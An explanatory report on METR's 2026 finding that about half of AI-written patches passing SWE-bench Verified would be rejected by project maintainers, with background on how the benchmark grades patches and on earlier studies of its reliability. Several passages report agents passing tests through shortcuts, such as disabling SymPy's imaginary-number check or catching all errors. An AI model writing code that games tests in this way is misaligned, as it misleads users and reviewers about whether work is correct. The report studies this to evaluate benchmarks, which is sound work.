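# METR's finding that half of SWE-bench-passing AI code would be rejected by maintainers

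## SWE-bench Verified and how open-source projects accept code

SWE-bench Verified tests AI programming on 500 problems from open-source software projects, most of them bug reports. A program runs tests on a model's proposed fix and marks it as a pass or a fail. In March 2026 METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, reported that the people who run these projects would reject roughly half of the AI-written fixes that pass. The estimate accounts for the same people, reviewing blind, also rejecting some human-written fixes that their projects had once accepted. It covers AI systems released between mid-2024 and September 2025, which had one attempt at each problem and no feedback. METR does not interpret the estimate as a limit on what AI can do, and notes that newer models might have different results.

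### How a change gets into a project

An open-source project publishes its code for anyone to read, copy and alter, but only a few people, called maintainers, are allowed to change the official version. Anyone else who wants to change it has to persuade them to accept the change. Many projects handle these requests on GitHub, a website that stores code and the discussion about it.

The process usually starts with an issue, a written bug report or change request that anyone can file. Somebody who wants to resolve the issue copies the code, edits the copy, and produces a patch, which is a line-by-line record of the changes. They then submit the patch to the project as a pull request. According to *Contributing*, the newcomers' guide for the popular Python testing tool pytest, people can then discuss the pull request, and its author can keep adding changes to it.

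Under continuous integration, or CI, a server automatically runs the project's tests on each pull request. It often also runs a linter, a program that checks code for style violations and common mistakes without executing it. A maintainer then reads the patch. On GitHub, a reviewer can comment, approve, or request changes. A request for changes lists what the author should fix before the pull request is merged, or accepted into the project's main code, so it rarely ends the review. It blocks the merge only if the project has turned on a rule to that effect, and GitHub lets a project's owners merge without an approving review. Normally the author revises the patch, the reviewer looks again, and a maintainer eventually merges it.

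Reviewers look for more than working code. scikit-learn's *Contributing*, the equivalent guide for a large machine-learning library, has a long checklist. The pull request should address an issue whose discussion has already settled on a plan. It should leave unrelated lines alone, follow the project's coding guidelines, and include comments and documentation. A bug fix needs new tests that fail on the old code and pass on the new. If the change is likely to affect users, the author adds an entry to the changelog, the list of what is new in each release. Anyone who renames a public function has to keep the old name working for two more releases, with a warning of when it will be removed. Two core developers must approve the result. At pytest, even people who can merge code need someone else to approve their own changes.

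Maintainers are this careful even with a five-line fix because later contributors will have to read, debug and build on the code, often years after its author has left the project.

### How SWE-bench turns merged pull requests into problems

A merged pull request that resolved an issue can be turned into a coding problem. The issue describes the task, the code before the fix is the starting point, and the tests the contributor added can be used to check a solution. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built the benchmark in *SWE-bench* this way. They collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and kept the roughly 11,400 that had been merged, resolved an issue and edited the project's test files. They then ran the tests before and after each human fix and removed every candidate in which no test went from failing to passing. They also tried to remove problems whose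 tests call a function introduced by the fix, since nobody could guess its name from the issue. This left 2,294 problems.

For each problem, SWE-bench splits the human contributor's changes in two. Edits to test files form the test patch, and the rest is the golden patch, the human-written solution that the project merged. The AI gets the text of the issue and the code from just before the fix, and has to write its own patch without seeing the test patch or the golden patch.

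In the 2023 experiments, the models saw a selection of files and then wrote a patch directly. Most later entrants have been agents, which are AI models that work in steps, reading files, editing code and running commands. The software that gives a model these tools and runs it as an agent is called a harness.

One of the problems comes from SymPy, a Python library for algebra. The issue reported that a function called `kernS` crashed on the input `(2*x)/(x-1)`. Suppose an agent has submitted a patch for it. The benchmark's automated grader, the program that does the marking, then goes through these steps:

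1. It restores SymPy's code to its state before the human fix and installs it, together with the other software that this version needs.
2. It applies the test patch, which here includes a check that `kernS` turns that input into the right algebraic expression.
3. It applies the agent's patch. If the patch is badly formatted, the grader tries to repair it, and records a failure if that does not work.
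4. It runs all the tests in the files that the test patch touches.
5. It compares the results with two lists that the benchmark's makers drew up in advance. Fail-to-pass tests are those that failed before the human fix and passed after it; the `kernS` check is one. Pass-to-pass tests passed both before and after, and they are there to catch a patch that breaks something which used to work.

The agent's patch resolves the problem only if every test on both lists passes, and a missing test counts as a failure. In the original benchmark, the median problem has one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests. A model's score is the percentage of problems it resolves.

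Nobody reads the code during this procedure. The grader cannot detect whether a patch duplicates a function from elsewhere in the project or leaves the documentation out of date. It runs only the test files that the human contributor edited, so a patch can break a part of the program that those files don't test and still pass.

Jimenez and colleagues warned that tests alone could not guarantee reliable code, because models' solutions were often less thorough, efficient or readable than human ones. They looked closely at 11 AI-written patches and found that the models tended to solve the exact problem with little regard for the style of the surrounding code. These shortcomings were hardly urgent at the time, because even their best-performing model, Claude 2, resolved only 1.96% of the problems.

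### False positives and false negatives

The grader can be wrong in two directions, as an invented example shows. A small program has a function that averages a list of numbers. Somebody files an issue reporting that the function crashes when the list is empty and asking for it to return 0 instead. The project's test checks that the average of an empty list is 0.

An agent submits a patch that catches every error inside the function and returns 0. The test passes, but a list with a stray word in it, which used to produce an error message, now silently produces an average of 0. A maintainer who read the patch would reject it. The patch is a false positive, meaning that the automated grader passes it although it should not be accepted.

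Now suppose the human who originally fixed the bug also made the function print a warning, "empty list, returning 0", and wrote a test for those exact words, although the issue never mentioned a warning. Another agent adds two tidy lines that return 0 if the list is empty. Its patch does everything the issue asked for, and the maintainer would be happy to have it, but the grader fails it because it doesn't print the warning. This is a false negative, an acceptable patch that the automated grader fails.

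False positives raise a benchmark score and false negatives lower it. The number of each depends on what counts as an acceptable patch. If a patch only has to do what the issue asked, an ugly but correct one is a legitimate pass. METR used the stricter standard of whether a maintainer would merge the patch, and by that standard the ugly patch may well be a false positive.

### The screening behind SWE-bench Verified

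The first major revision of SWE-bench dealt almost entirely with false negatives. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presented a smaller version of the benchmark, which the company developed with SWE-bench's original creators because it suspected that the full set underestimated models' abilities.

One of its examples comes from scikit-learn. A user noticed that a function ignored a setting called `copy` and asked whether they were missing something. The project decided to phase out the setting and warn anyone who still used it. The benchmark's test therefore requires the exact wording of that warning, including the version numbers. The contributor and reviewers agreed on the wording in the pull request discussion, which the agent cannot see, so even a very good programmer who saw only the issue would almost certainly fail.

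To find such cases, OpenAI had 93 software developers with Python experience examine 1,699 randomly chosen problems. Three developers rated each problem, on a scale from 0 to 3, for how vague the issue was and for whether the fail-to-pass tests would reject valid solutions. OpenAI discarded a problem if any one of the three gave it a 2 or 3. The developers flagged 38.3% of the problems for vague issues and 61.1% for unfair tests. Including a few other defects, OpenAI discarded 68.3% of the sample, which it admitted was probably overzealous. From the remaining problems, it took as many as possible that would take a developer more than an hour, then drew others at random to reach 500. It also helped build a new version of the grading software so that installation faults would no longer cause good patches to fail.

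GPT-4o, OpenAI's own model, scored 16% on the full benchmark and 33.2% on SWE-bench Verified. Part of that increase came from an easier mix of problems. But scores also rose among problems of similar difficulty, as one would expect if the screening had removed impossible ones.

"Verified" means only that human developers checked that the issue is clear enough and that the tests are fair to a correct solution. They could note other serious flaws in a free-text box, including tests that would be easy to trick, but neither rating measured whether bad patches could pass the tests. No one checked whether the patches that passed were fit to merge.

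The screening also left mostly small jobs. In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, an analysis for the research organisation Epoch AI, Brand and Denain (2025) report that the developers expected 39% of the fixes to take an experienced engineer less than 15 minutes and another 52% to take less than an hour. The developers expected only three of the 500 problems to take more than four hours. Nearly half of the problems come from one project, the web framework Django. Brand and Denain were fairly confident in the quality of the problems, but they too pointed out that a patch could pass the tests and introduce bugs that the tests do not cover, which would make the reported scores too high.

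### Why the score became so widely quoted

Earlier coding benchmarks mostly used short, self-contained puzzles. SWE-bench used real bugs in large programs and still produced a single score that anyone with the computing budget could reproduce without hiring reviewers. *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 133 studies, credits SWE-bench with turning issue resolution into a concrete and reproducible research problem.

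SWE-bench Verified also had a public leaderboard, which was useful to companies with products to sell. Martinez and Franch (2026), in *What's in a Benchmark?*, counted 133 entries by September 2025. Companies alone had submitted 74 of them, from firms with fewer than 50 employees up to Amazon and Google, and the best entry resolved 76.8% of the problems. In *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update* (2026), the programmer Simon Willison called it one of the benchmarks that the labs "love to list" when they release a model. OpenAI also used it as one of several measures in its Preparedness Framework, the company's system for tracking dangerous capabilities, to help gauge how far a model could act on its own. The company stopped reporting the score in February 2026, when the best result was 80.9%, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*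 (2026).

SWE-bench Verified scores have risen quickly on realistic work, which makes them hard for AI forecasters to ignore and easy to read as the share of such work that AI can now do. METR asked whether a model that scores 60% can resolve 60% of real open-source issues.

METR had its own reasons to ask whether maintainers would merge passing patches. It tracks AI progress partly by time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, at which a model succeeds half the time, and this measure also depends on what counts as a success. In early 2025, METR had also run a study in which open-source developers worked more slowly when they used AI. The result surprised both METR and outside experts, in part because the best models of the time could already resolve 40% to 52% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified by themselves. METR cautiously suggests that the slowdown may be slightly less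 surprising if many of those passing patches were not fit to merge.

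## Early evidence that passing tests was not enough, 2024 to 2025

People who study automatic program repair knew long before SWE-bench that a patch can pass its tests and still be wrong. In 2015, researchers examined 84 computer-generated patches that had passed the tests for an older collection of Java bugs and judged only 11 correct, as Wang, Pradel and Liu recount in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025). AI papers and company blog posts about SWE-bench seldom mentioned the problem, according to Martinez and Franch. Starting in late 2024, several groups measured it.

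### Wrong patches that passed the tests

Aleithan, Xue and colleagues (2024), in *SWE-Bench+*, read patches that SWE-agent, an early harness, had produced with OpenAI's GPT-4 on the full SWE-bench. They included only the 251 patches that had passed every test according to their logs. Three of the researchers separately compared each patch with the golden patch, looking at which files and lines it changed and what the issue had asked for, then settled their disagreements with the rest of the team.

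They judged 32 of the 251 patches (12.75%) to be incorrect. Another 37 (14.74%) were incomplete, often because they skipped special cases that the golden patch handled, and nine changed the wrong files or functions. In 82 further cases, the issue or its discussion already gave the solution. A patch copied from there may be good code, but it is weak evidence of the agent's skill.

When Aleithan and colleagues removed all of these patches, the agent's score fell from 12.47% to 3.97%. That drop exaggerates how many patches were wrong, since about half of the removed patches were the ones with leaked solutions. The higher score also includes 35 patches whose logs did not confirm that every test had passed. The figures for SWE-bench Verified are more useful. Of the agent's 112 passing patches on that set, 14 were incorrect and 11 were incomplete, so OpenAI's screening had not eliminated the problem.

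Judging patches by eye is also error-prone, and one of the paper's own examples is doubtful. Django's OrderedSet data type stores its elements as dictionary keys, and an issue asked for a way to go through them in reverse. The golden patch reverses the dictionary, while the agent's patch reverses the dictionary's keys. Aleithan and colleagues called the agent's patch incorrect because they thought the outputs would differ. But reversing a dictionary in modern Python gives its keys in reverse order, so the two patches should do the same thing. Golden patches are also an imperfect standard. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes that they may contain unrelated changes or represent only one of several acceptable designs.

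Wang and colleagues relied on running code instead. They studied three agents that had resolved between 53% and 62% of SWE-bench Verified, which gave them 877 passing patches. They ran all the test files in each project, not just the ones the automated grader uses. If a patch failed a test that the golden patch passed, they repeated the test 20 times on the golden patch to check that the test was reliable. On average, 7.8% of the passing patches were wrong, and the agents' scores fell by 4.5 percentage points. One of these patches changed how Django encodes session data in an older format, and the result no longer worked with the function that decodes the data.

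A project's own tests have gaps too, so Wang and colleagues also built PatchDiff, which uses a language model to write new tests that the agent's patch passes and the golden patch fails, or the other way round. It found such a difference for 29.6% of the passing patches. A difference is not necessarily an error, so the researchers examined 77 of these patches by hand. They found 22 definitely wrong and four fine. They could not judge the other 51 because the issues did not specify what the program should do where the patches differed.

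One of the wrong patches was for a bug in how SymPy, the algebra library, creates points. Under a certain setting, trying to create an ordinary point raised an error about imaginary coordinates, which are not permitted. The human contributor corrected the check for imaginary numbers, while the agent turned the check off under that setting. The agent's patch removed the error and passed the tests, but it also let SymPy accept points with imaginary coordinates.

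From the sample, Wang and colleagues estimated that 11.0% of all passing patches were wrong. They counted only definite errors, so the true share could be much higher. Half of the 22 wrong patches in the sample had passed all of the project's tests.

Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *UTBoost*, applied a similar method to agents from the public leaderboards. They had a language model write extra tests, then reviewed by hand the cases where the golden patch and the agent's patch gave different results. In SWE-bench Verified, they found 26 problems whose tests were too weak. Agents had submitted 584 passing patches for these problems, and 92 were wrong. One problem asked for a change to seaborn, a library for drawing charts, so that it could handle missing data when fitting a curve. The original test covered only the case where both the x and the y values had gaps. An agent's patch passed this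 test but stopped with an error when only x had a gap.

Yu and colleagues also found that the grading software misread some test results, for instance when a test's output ran over two lines. Fixing this exposed another 79 wrong patches that had passed on SWE-bench Verified. Together, both kinds of correction changed the rank of 11 entries on the Verified leaderboard.

These studies disagree about how common wrong patches were, partly because they used different agents and different definitions of wrong. On SWE-bench Verified, about one passing patch in ten was demonstrably wrong, and outsiders could not tell whether a larger group was right or wrong. One in ten is far from half, but all three studies examined what the code did when it ran. Wang and colleagues even set aside failures of tests that check only coding conventions, such as stray spaces at the end of a line. A maintainer would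 check those too, among many other things.

### METR's productivity trial

METR came to this question through an experiment on whether AI makes programmers faster. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects. The developers had worked on their projects for an average of five years, and the projects averaged over a million lines of code.

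The developers listed real issues that they wanted to work on and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned each issue to be done either without generative AI or with any AI tools the developer chose, including none. Most developers used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The developers submitted their work to the project as usual, made the changes reviewers requested, and reported their total time. They completed 246 issues, which took two hours on average.

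Issues took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%. The developers had expected AI to reduce their time by 24%, and after the study they still believed it had reduced it by 20%. Outside experts were further off, with economists predicting a reduction of 39% and machine-learning researchers 38%.

SWE-bench Verified scores gave developers good reason to expect that AI tools would save them time. METR had also measured Claude 3.7 Sonnet's time horizon at about an hour, meaning that it succeeded about half the time on tasks that take a person an hour. Many issues in the trial were about that long. Developers should have been able to save time by giving the tool each issue, keeping the patches that worked, and doing the rest themselves.

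Screen recordings showed that when the developers could use AI, they wrote less code themselves and instead spent time prompting the AI, waiting for it, and checking and cleaning up its output. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, and most said they had to make major changes to clean up its code. Becker and colleagues looked at 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five: the AI's unreliability, its lack of unwritten knowledge about the project, the developers' excessive optimism about AI, their familiarity with the code, and the size and complexity of the projects. The trial was too small to separate these causes with any confidence.

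Unlike SWE-bench, the study also covered code review, so its timings included the work developers did to make working but untidy AI patches acceptable to the project. If most of the AI's successes were patches like this, the benchmark scores and the measured slowdown could both be correct.

The trial covered experts working on code they knew extremely well, with the tools of early 2025, so it does not show that AI slows programmers down in general. METR (2025) considered it much stronger evidence that people are bad at estimating how much AI speeds them up. METR (2026) concluded that the tools of late 2025 probably made open-source developers faster.

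### METR's August 2025 pilot

Becker and colleagues' paper mentioned preliminary evidence that agents could often write the core of a solution but left out documentation or important tests, or broke the project's style rules. METR's *Research Update* presented this evidence in August 2025. It compared whether each patch passed the tests written by the human who had originally done the job with whether a person who read the patch thought it was ready to merge.

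METR took 18 issues from two projects in the productivity trial. Fifteen came from stdlib-js, a JavaScript library with eight million lines of code, and three from hypothesis, a Python testing tool with about 100,000 lines. The projects' developers had taken between 20 minutes and four hours per issue, with an average of 1.3 hours. METR picked issues whose human solution came with tests, starting with the shortest. Its staff read all of them and concluded that an outsider could solve them without private information.

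The agent was Claude 3.7 Sonnet in a simple harness that let it view, search and edit files and run commands. Its instructions were to solve the issue, check that the solution worked, run any linting steps the project had, and submit a pull request to a copy of the project. It never saw the human's tests. It had internet access and in several runs found the human's finished pull request on GitHub, so METR excluded those runs.

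The agent passed the tests 38% of the time, give or take 19 percentage points. For the manual review, METR picked one run per issue at random and reviewed 15 of the 18 before running out of time. The reviewers checked each patch for five types of fault and counted it as mergeable only if it had none. No patch was mergeable as it stood, including the four that had passed the tests.

The table gives the share of patches with each type of fault.

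| Type of fault | Patches that failed the tests (11) | Patches that passed the tests (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Core functionality missing or incorrect | 100% | 25% |
| Major parts of the work lack adequate tests | 91% | 100% |
| Key documentation missing or below the project's standard | 89%* | 75% |
| Linting, formatting or typing problems | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems with code quality, such as verbose or brittle code | 64% | 50% |

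*Excludes two issues that needed no documentation.

Every patch had at least three of these faults, and three patches had all five. The columns differ greatly only in the first row, as expected, because the tests check core functionality. In the other rows, passing patches did about as badly as failing ones. That similarity may be partly luck, since only four patches passed and each one moves a figure by 25 percentage points. Still, the table shows no sign that an agent which got the logic right was also more careful about everything else.

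One passing patch, for example, was for an issue in stdlib-js that asked for a new function, `sliceGraphemeClusters`, to cut a piece out of a string without splitting what a reader sees as one character. JavaScript's built-in function for cutting strings can split emoji. A family of four may look like a single symbol, but the computer stores it as several characters joined together, so a cut in the wrong place leaves only part of the family. The issue named the function's three inputs and linked to related code in the project.

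The human contributor had written 26 tests for the function, covering emoji with different skin tones, Hindi and Chinese text, and positions counted from the end of the string. The agent's version passed them all, so it would have counted as a success on SWE-bench, and METR's reviewer considered it functionally identical to the human version. But the agent wrote its own helper for counting visible characters instead of using the function stdlib-js already had. It also added unnecessary input type checks, and its code was longer than the human's. The pull request lacked adequate tests, its documentation fell short of the project's standards, and it had linting or formatting problems.

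METR estimated that this patch would take 15 minutes to fix, the shortest time for any passing patch. The average was 26 minutes for passing patches and 42 minutes for all 15 patches. The original jobs had taken 1.3 hours on average, so a passing patch still left about a third of the work. METR described these estimates as very rough. They came from comparing the agent's patch with the human one, and nobody carried out the repairs.

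The results fit the idea that patches that passed the tests but still needed work contributed to the slowdown in the trial. A pass rate of 38% on jobs that average 1.3 hours is close to what you would expect from a model with a time horizon of about an hour, so these issues were not unusually difficult when judged by tests alone. The agent fell short on requirements that the tests did not cover, and a developer who used its patch would have had to do that work.

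METR suspected that training methods might be part of the cause. Companies often reward a model for passing automatic checks, and it is hard to write an automatic check for good documentation. But METR also noticed that the agent usually made a decent start on the tests and documentation, so these skills might be improving as quickly as the ability to write working code, though from a lower starting point.

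### Weaknesses of the pilot

Zero mergeable patches out of 15 is less conclusive than it sounds, because 11 of the patches had failed the tests and SWE-bench would have rejected them too. Only four had passed. Even if half of all passing patches were mergeable, a random sample of four would contain no mergeable ones about one time in 16. METR's first chart of the results mistakenly showed a confidence interval of zero to zero, which METR later corrected.

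The reviewers worked for METR and were not maintainers of either project. They knew an AI had written the patches, and they did not put any human pull requests through the same five checks. This makes the zero hard to interpret, because people's first drafts often need changes too, and a strict enough reviewer might have found a fault in every one.

The human solutions were also much longer, changing more than 500 lines on average, compared with about 17 in the part of SWE-bench Verified that METR studied later. A patch of that size has many more places for a missing test or a formatting mistake. Some of the issues, like the one about slicing strings, required a new function with its own documentation and tests, whereas many SWE-bench fixes change a few lines of a function that already has both. Both projects are also large and have strict standards, and METR pointed out that agents might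 do better in projects with looser ones.

A better harness might also have helped. METR spent only a few hours on the agent's instructions, which did not mention documentation, so it's not surprising that the agent often neglected it. A reminder about the project's standards, or a few examples of good pull requests, could have removed some of the faults. It might not have removed them all, since the instructions did tell the agent to run the project's linting steps and 11 of the 15 patches still had linting, formatting or typing problems.

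METR addressed several of these weaknesses in its March 2026 study. It brought in maintainers, added a comparison with human fixes, and covered five models and 95 issues. But the projects were again large and well established, and METR again used a single harness.

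## How METR ran the March 2026 review

For its March 2026 study, METR took patches that agents had already written for SWE-bench Verified and asked maintainers of the relevant projects whether they would merge them. Parker Whitfill, Cheryl Wu, Joel Becker and Nate Rush ran the study, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*. Becker and Rush had also worked on the productivity trial.

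### Four maintainers from three projects

METR sent cold emails to active maintainers and recruited four. Two work on scikit-learn, one on pytest, and one on Sphinx, a tool that turns a program's documentation into web pages and manuals. METR paid them by the hour, with a bonus if their peers rated their reviews as high quality. The bonus gave them a reason to read carefully even though nobody was going to use the code.

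SWE-bench Verified draws on 12 projects, and these three supply 95 of its 500 issues. Django, which supplies nearly half of the 500, is not among the three. To check whether the 95 issues were unusual, METR compared the models' automated grader scores on them with their scores on the whole benchmark, and the two were close. The sample is therefore about as hard as the rest of the benchmark when judged by tests. This comparison does not measure how strict Django's maintainers are, and METR would have had to recruit some of them to find out.

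The small number of reviewers is a bigger weakness. Pytest and Sphinx each had one reviewer, who judged all of that project's patches. The two scikit-learn maintainers each reviewed a random share of that project's patches, although a real scikit-learn pull request needs two approvals. The gap between the grader's verdicts and the maintainers' was more than twice as wide for pytest as for scikit-learn, but with only one pytest reviewer, there is no way to tell whether the project or the person is stricter.

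METR's confidence intervals don't account for how the results might change with a different group of four maintainers. METR computed the intervals by repeatedly redrawing patches at random from the sample and measuring how much the results moved, so they only cover the uncertainty from which patches happened to be in the sample.

Simon Ritter, deputy chief technical officer of the Java company Azul, said in LeadDev's *AI-generated code passes far more automated tests than human* (2026) that many of the rejections for poor code quality probably reflected the maintainer's personal opinion of good style. METR agrees that reviews are partly subjective, and tried to correct for this by having the same maintainers review human-written patches too.

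### Five models in one harness

METR used patches from runs that Epoch AI had published on its benchmarking website, and didn't run any agents itself for this study. Each model had attempted each issue once. The table shows how many of the patches from the three projects passed the automated grader and went to the maintainers.

| Model | Released | Passing patches reviewed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (original version) | June 2024 | 30 |
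| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 51 |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 60 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 61 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 63 |

Four of the five models come from Anthropic. METR chose them because Anthropic had held the top score on SWE-bench Verified for most of the benchmark's history. The fifth comes from OpenAI, and the study includes none from Google or the makers of open-weight models.

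The models were also no longer the newest when the study came out. The Decoder pointed out that much of the recent excitement about AI coding was about GPT-5.2 Thinking and Claude Opus 4.5, and that METR had tested only weaker predecessors. METR lists this as a limitation. Becker wrote on X that AI capabilities were doubling every three to six months, so even a gap of two to ten times would close quickly.

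All the runs used Epoch AI's harness and predate a major upgrade to it in February 2026. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, the upgrade significantly improved models' performance. Brand and Denain wrote in June 2025 that the earlier version used tools from SWE-agent, and that some models often failed issues because they called these tools incorrectly. As an example of how much a harness can matter, they noted that a custom one had raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score on the benchmark from 62.3% to 70.2%.

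METR acknowledges that Epoch AI's scores tended to be lower than the ones AI companies reported for the same models. It guesses that this affects the grader's scores and the maintainers' scores about equally. That seems reasonable for problems like failed tool calls, which stop an agent from producing a working patch. But a harness can also include instructions to read the project's style guide, or to review and tidy the patch before submitting it. Such instructions would probably improve a patch's chances with a maintainer much more than its chances of passing the tests. METR had only one harness to work with, so it couldn't check this and suggests the question for future research.

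### Preparing and counting the patches

METR excluded the corrupted patches, which were about 2% of Epoch AI's set. It also deleted debugging files that agents had left behind, because nobody had told the agents to remove them. For the first few patches, METR instead kept these files and asked the maintainers to ignore them. Both approaches help the agents, since a maintainer would normally ask a contributor to remove such files. METR made no other changes to the patches.

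The maintainers reviewed every patch that had passed the grader. METR assumed they would have rejected the patches that failed, and had them review only 31 of those, some in a pilot and some in a later check.

METR reports that the maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written patches. Some coverage, including AttractivePenguin's post *SWE-bench Scores Are Lying to You* on the programmers' site DEV Community, wrongly took this to mean that all 296 had passed. METR doesn't set out the sum, but the number of passing patches its appendix gives for each model adds up to 265. The other 31 failed, and METR kept them out of its main analysis, so they don't affect the headline result.

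### What the maintainers saw

METR uploaded the patches to private copies of the projects on GitHub, with the code as it was when the issue was still open. The maintainers could then read and comment on a patch with the tools they use every day. METR asked them to review as they would in real life, with two exceptions.

The maintainers reviewed the patches without continuous integration because METR could not keep these automatic checks running on such old versions of the code. They therefore saw no test results or linter warnings. METR told them that the patches had passed an automated grader built from tests and asked them to do their best without the usual tools.

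It is hard to say whether the lack of automated checks made the reviews harsher or more lenient. In a real project, a linter would have flagged many small style problems before a maintainer looked at the patch, and the contributor could have fixed them in minutes. Here the maintainer had to find them, and might then have asked for changes. But continuous integration would also have run more tests than the grader does, which is how Wang, Pradel and Liu had caught wrong patches. Without them, a maintainer could easily approve a patch that broke something far from the lines it changed.

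For the second exception, METR told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, because nobody had asked the agents to write proper ones. METR calls this choice generous to the AI. All four passing patches in its 2025 pilot had lacked adequate tests, so maintainers applying their usual rules would probably have sent back many more patches. METR made no such exception for documentation, so the maintainers could still ask for changes if a patch left it out.

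The code was also older than what maintainers normally review. Brand and Denain found that half of the issues in SWE-bench Verified date from 2020 or earlier, and some are as much as 12 years old. A reviewer in 2026 had to recall how the project worked back then, and might have applied rules the project adopted later. METR lists this as one way its review was not fully realistic. It also warns that the rules may keep changing as agents write and review a growing share of open-source code.

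### What METR asked them

For each patch, the maintainers either accepted it or requested changes. They explained the decision in their own words and also answered some set questions:

- If they requested changes, what was the main reason? They could choose between a failure of core functionality, damage to other code, and poor code quality.
- How far had the patch got towards something they could merge, from 0% to 100%?
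- How long did the review take?
- How long would they have needed to write a proper patch from scratch?
- How confident were they in the decision, from 1 to 10?

The progress question adds detail that a yes-or-no decision leaves out. A maintainer might request changes both to a patch that needs one comment reworded and to one based on a misunderstanding of the bug, but would presumably give the first a much higher progress score.

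METR's published results use the decisions, the reasons and the progress scores, but not the two time estimates or the confidence ratings. The time estimates could have given a rough idea of how much work a typical AI patch saves a maintainer, even when it isn't ready to merge.

### Reviewing the same issue several times

Five models attempted the same issues, so a maintainer could see up to five AI solutions to one bug, and sometimes a human one as well. The first review might affect the later ones. A maintainer may have less patience with a clumsy fix after reading an elegant one, and will find mistakes faster after spending an hour understanding the bug.

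METR split the reviews into waves to limit this. No issue appeared more than once in a wave, and each wave mixed patches from different models. Afterwards, METR tested whether the maintainers had become stricter or more lenient from one wave to the next. It used a regression that controlled for the model and issue behind each patch, so that harder issues or weaker models in a wave would not be mistaken for stricter reviewing.

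The chance of acceptance rose by an estimated 1.6 percentage points with each wave. The p-value was 0.67, so a change at least this large in either direction would be quite likely even if the order made no difference. METR concluded there was no evidence of an ordering effect.

This is reassuring, but it doesn't rule out a moderate effect. The standard error was 0.037, which gives a 95% confidence interval from about 6 points stricter to about 9 points more lenient per wave. Over several waves, a change near either end of that range would add up to a large one. The test would also miss effects that don't build steadily, such as a maintainer judging a patch harshly because the one just before it was particularly good.

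METR says the regression included 329 reviewed patches that had passed the grader, but the counts elsewhere in the study add up to 312 (265 passing AI patches and 47 human ones). METR doesn't explain the other 17.

### Why METR added human patches

METR also had the maintainers review human-written golden patches, to help tell whether they rejected an AI patch because it was bad or because they were just being strict that day. To save time, it used a random sample of 47 golden patches, about half of the total. METR told the maintainers that humans had written some of the patches, but didn't say which ones or that those patches were already part of the project.

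If the maintainers had always agreed with their projects' past decisions, they would have accepted all 47. They accepted 68%, and METR used this figure to adjust the AI results.

The golden patches help with several of the weaknesses above. A maintainer who dislikes a common coding style, lacks the linter or can't remember how the project worked in 2016 has the same trouble with a human patch. These problems should lower the acceptance of both groups, so comparing the two removes at least part of the effect. It can't remove problems that affect one group more than the other. The two obvious ones are that the maintainers may have guessed which patches were by AI and that the humans had been able to revise their work.

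### Whether the maintainers could guess the author

METR hid where the patches came from, but it doesn't claim the maintainers couldn't work it out. They might have recognised a golden patch, since it was already in their project. AI-written code also has patterns that an experienced reader may notice.

Readers of the study quickly raised the same doubt. In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs would not be merged* (2026), a discussion that mustaphah started on the technology forum Hacker News, one commenter thought that hiding the source would be especially hard for older models. Another said that the reviewer in one of METR's published examples had called out obvious AI slop. Someone else replied that the criticism was fair whoever had written the code, because the patch contained a useless comment that only described what the next piece of code did. These are anonymous opinions about a single review,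 but they show that the problem is hard to settle because the features that give AI code away are often real faults.

It matters whether maintainers judge a patch more harshly when they believe an AI wrote it. Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026), in *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review*, tested a version of this question at Microsoft. They had 447 software engineers review the same four pieces of code, with randomly assigned labels giving the author's seniority and whether the author had used AI. The AI label had no detectable effect on how the engineers rated the code or its author. But the engineers rated identical code as lower in quality, less readable and less secure when the label said a junior colleague had written it, which shows that the experiment could detect bias.

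Nearly all of those engineers, 97.8%, used AI to write code themselves. Butler and colleagues contrast their result with earlier studies that found a penalty. At a large Chinese technology company, reviewers rated engineers who used AI as 9% less competent, and the effect came from reviewers who had not adopted AI tools. In an experiment from before large language models, software engineers rejected patches more often when the patches were labeled as machine-written. That experiment is closer to METR's situation in one respect, because METR's patches had no human author, whereas the Microsoft labels named a human author who had used AI as a tool.

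A more recent survey of 239 practitioners, *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), also suggests that reviewers treat AI-written pull requests differently. Respondents said they were more likely to withhold approval from an AI-written pull request if they were still uncertain about it, and that they wanted a clear statement of who was responsible for the code. The survey relied on self-reports and did not observe reviews.

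The maintainers may therefore have been somewhat harder on patches that looked like AI work, which would exaggerate the gap between AI and human patches. The size of this effect is unknown, because METR doesn't report asking them to guess who wrote each patch. The gap would also widen if maintainers recognised the human-written golden patches and accepted more of them as a result. That probably didn't happen often, since they rejected almost a third of those patches.

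### One attempt and no feedback

The agents submitted one patch for each issue and received no feedback, a limitation METR states in the study's opening summary. A request for changes rarely ends an ordinary review, but METR counted it as a failure, so "would not be merged" means the maintainer would not have merged the patch as first submitted.

Human pull requests often need changes as well. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Watanabe, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared 567 pull requests made using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with 567 human ones from the same projects and the same developers. Among the merged pull requests, 58.5% of the human ones and 54.9% of the Claude Code ones went in without revision. So about two in five of the merged human pull requests changed between submission and merging, and many of those might have failed by METR's rule too.

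The similar figures for the two groups don't mean that METR's agents would have done as well as people. For each Claude Code pull request, a developer decided that the work was worth submitting and may have corrected it first. Nobody filtered or corrected the patches in METR's study, except to remove the debugging files.

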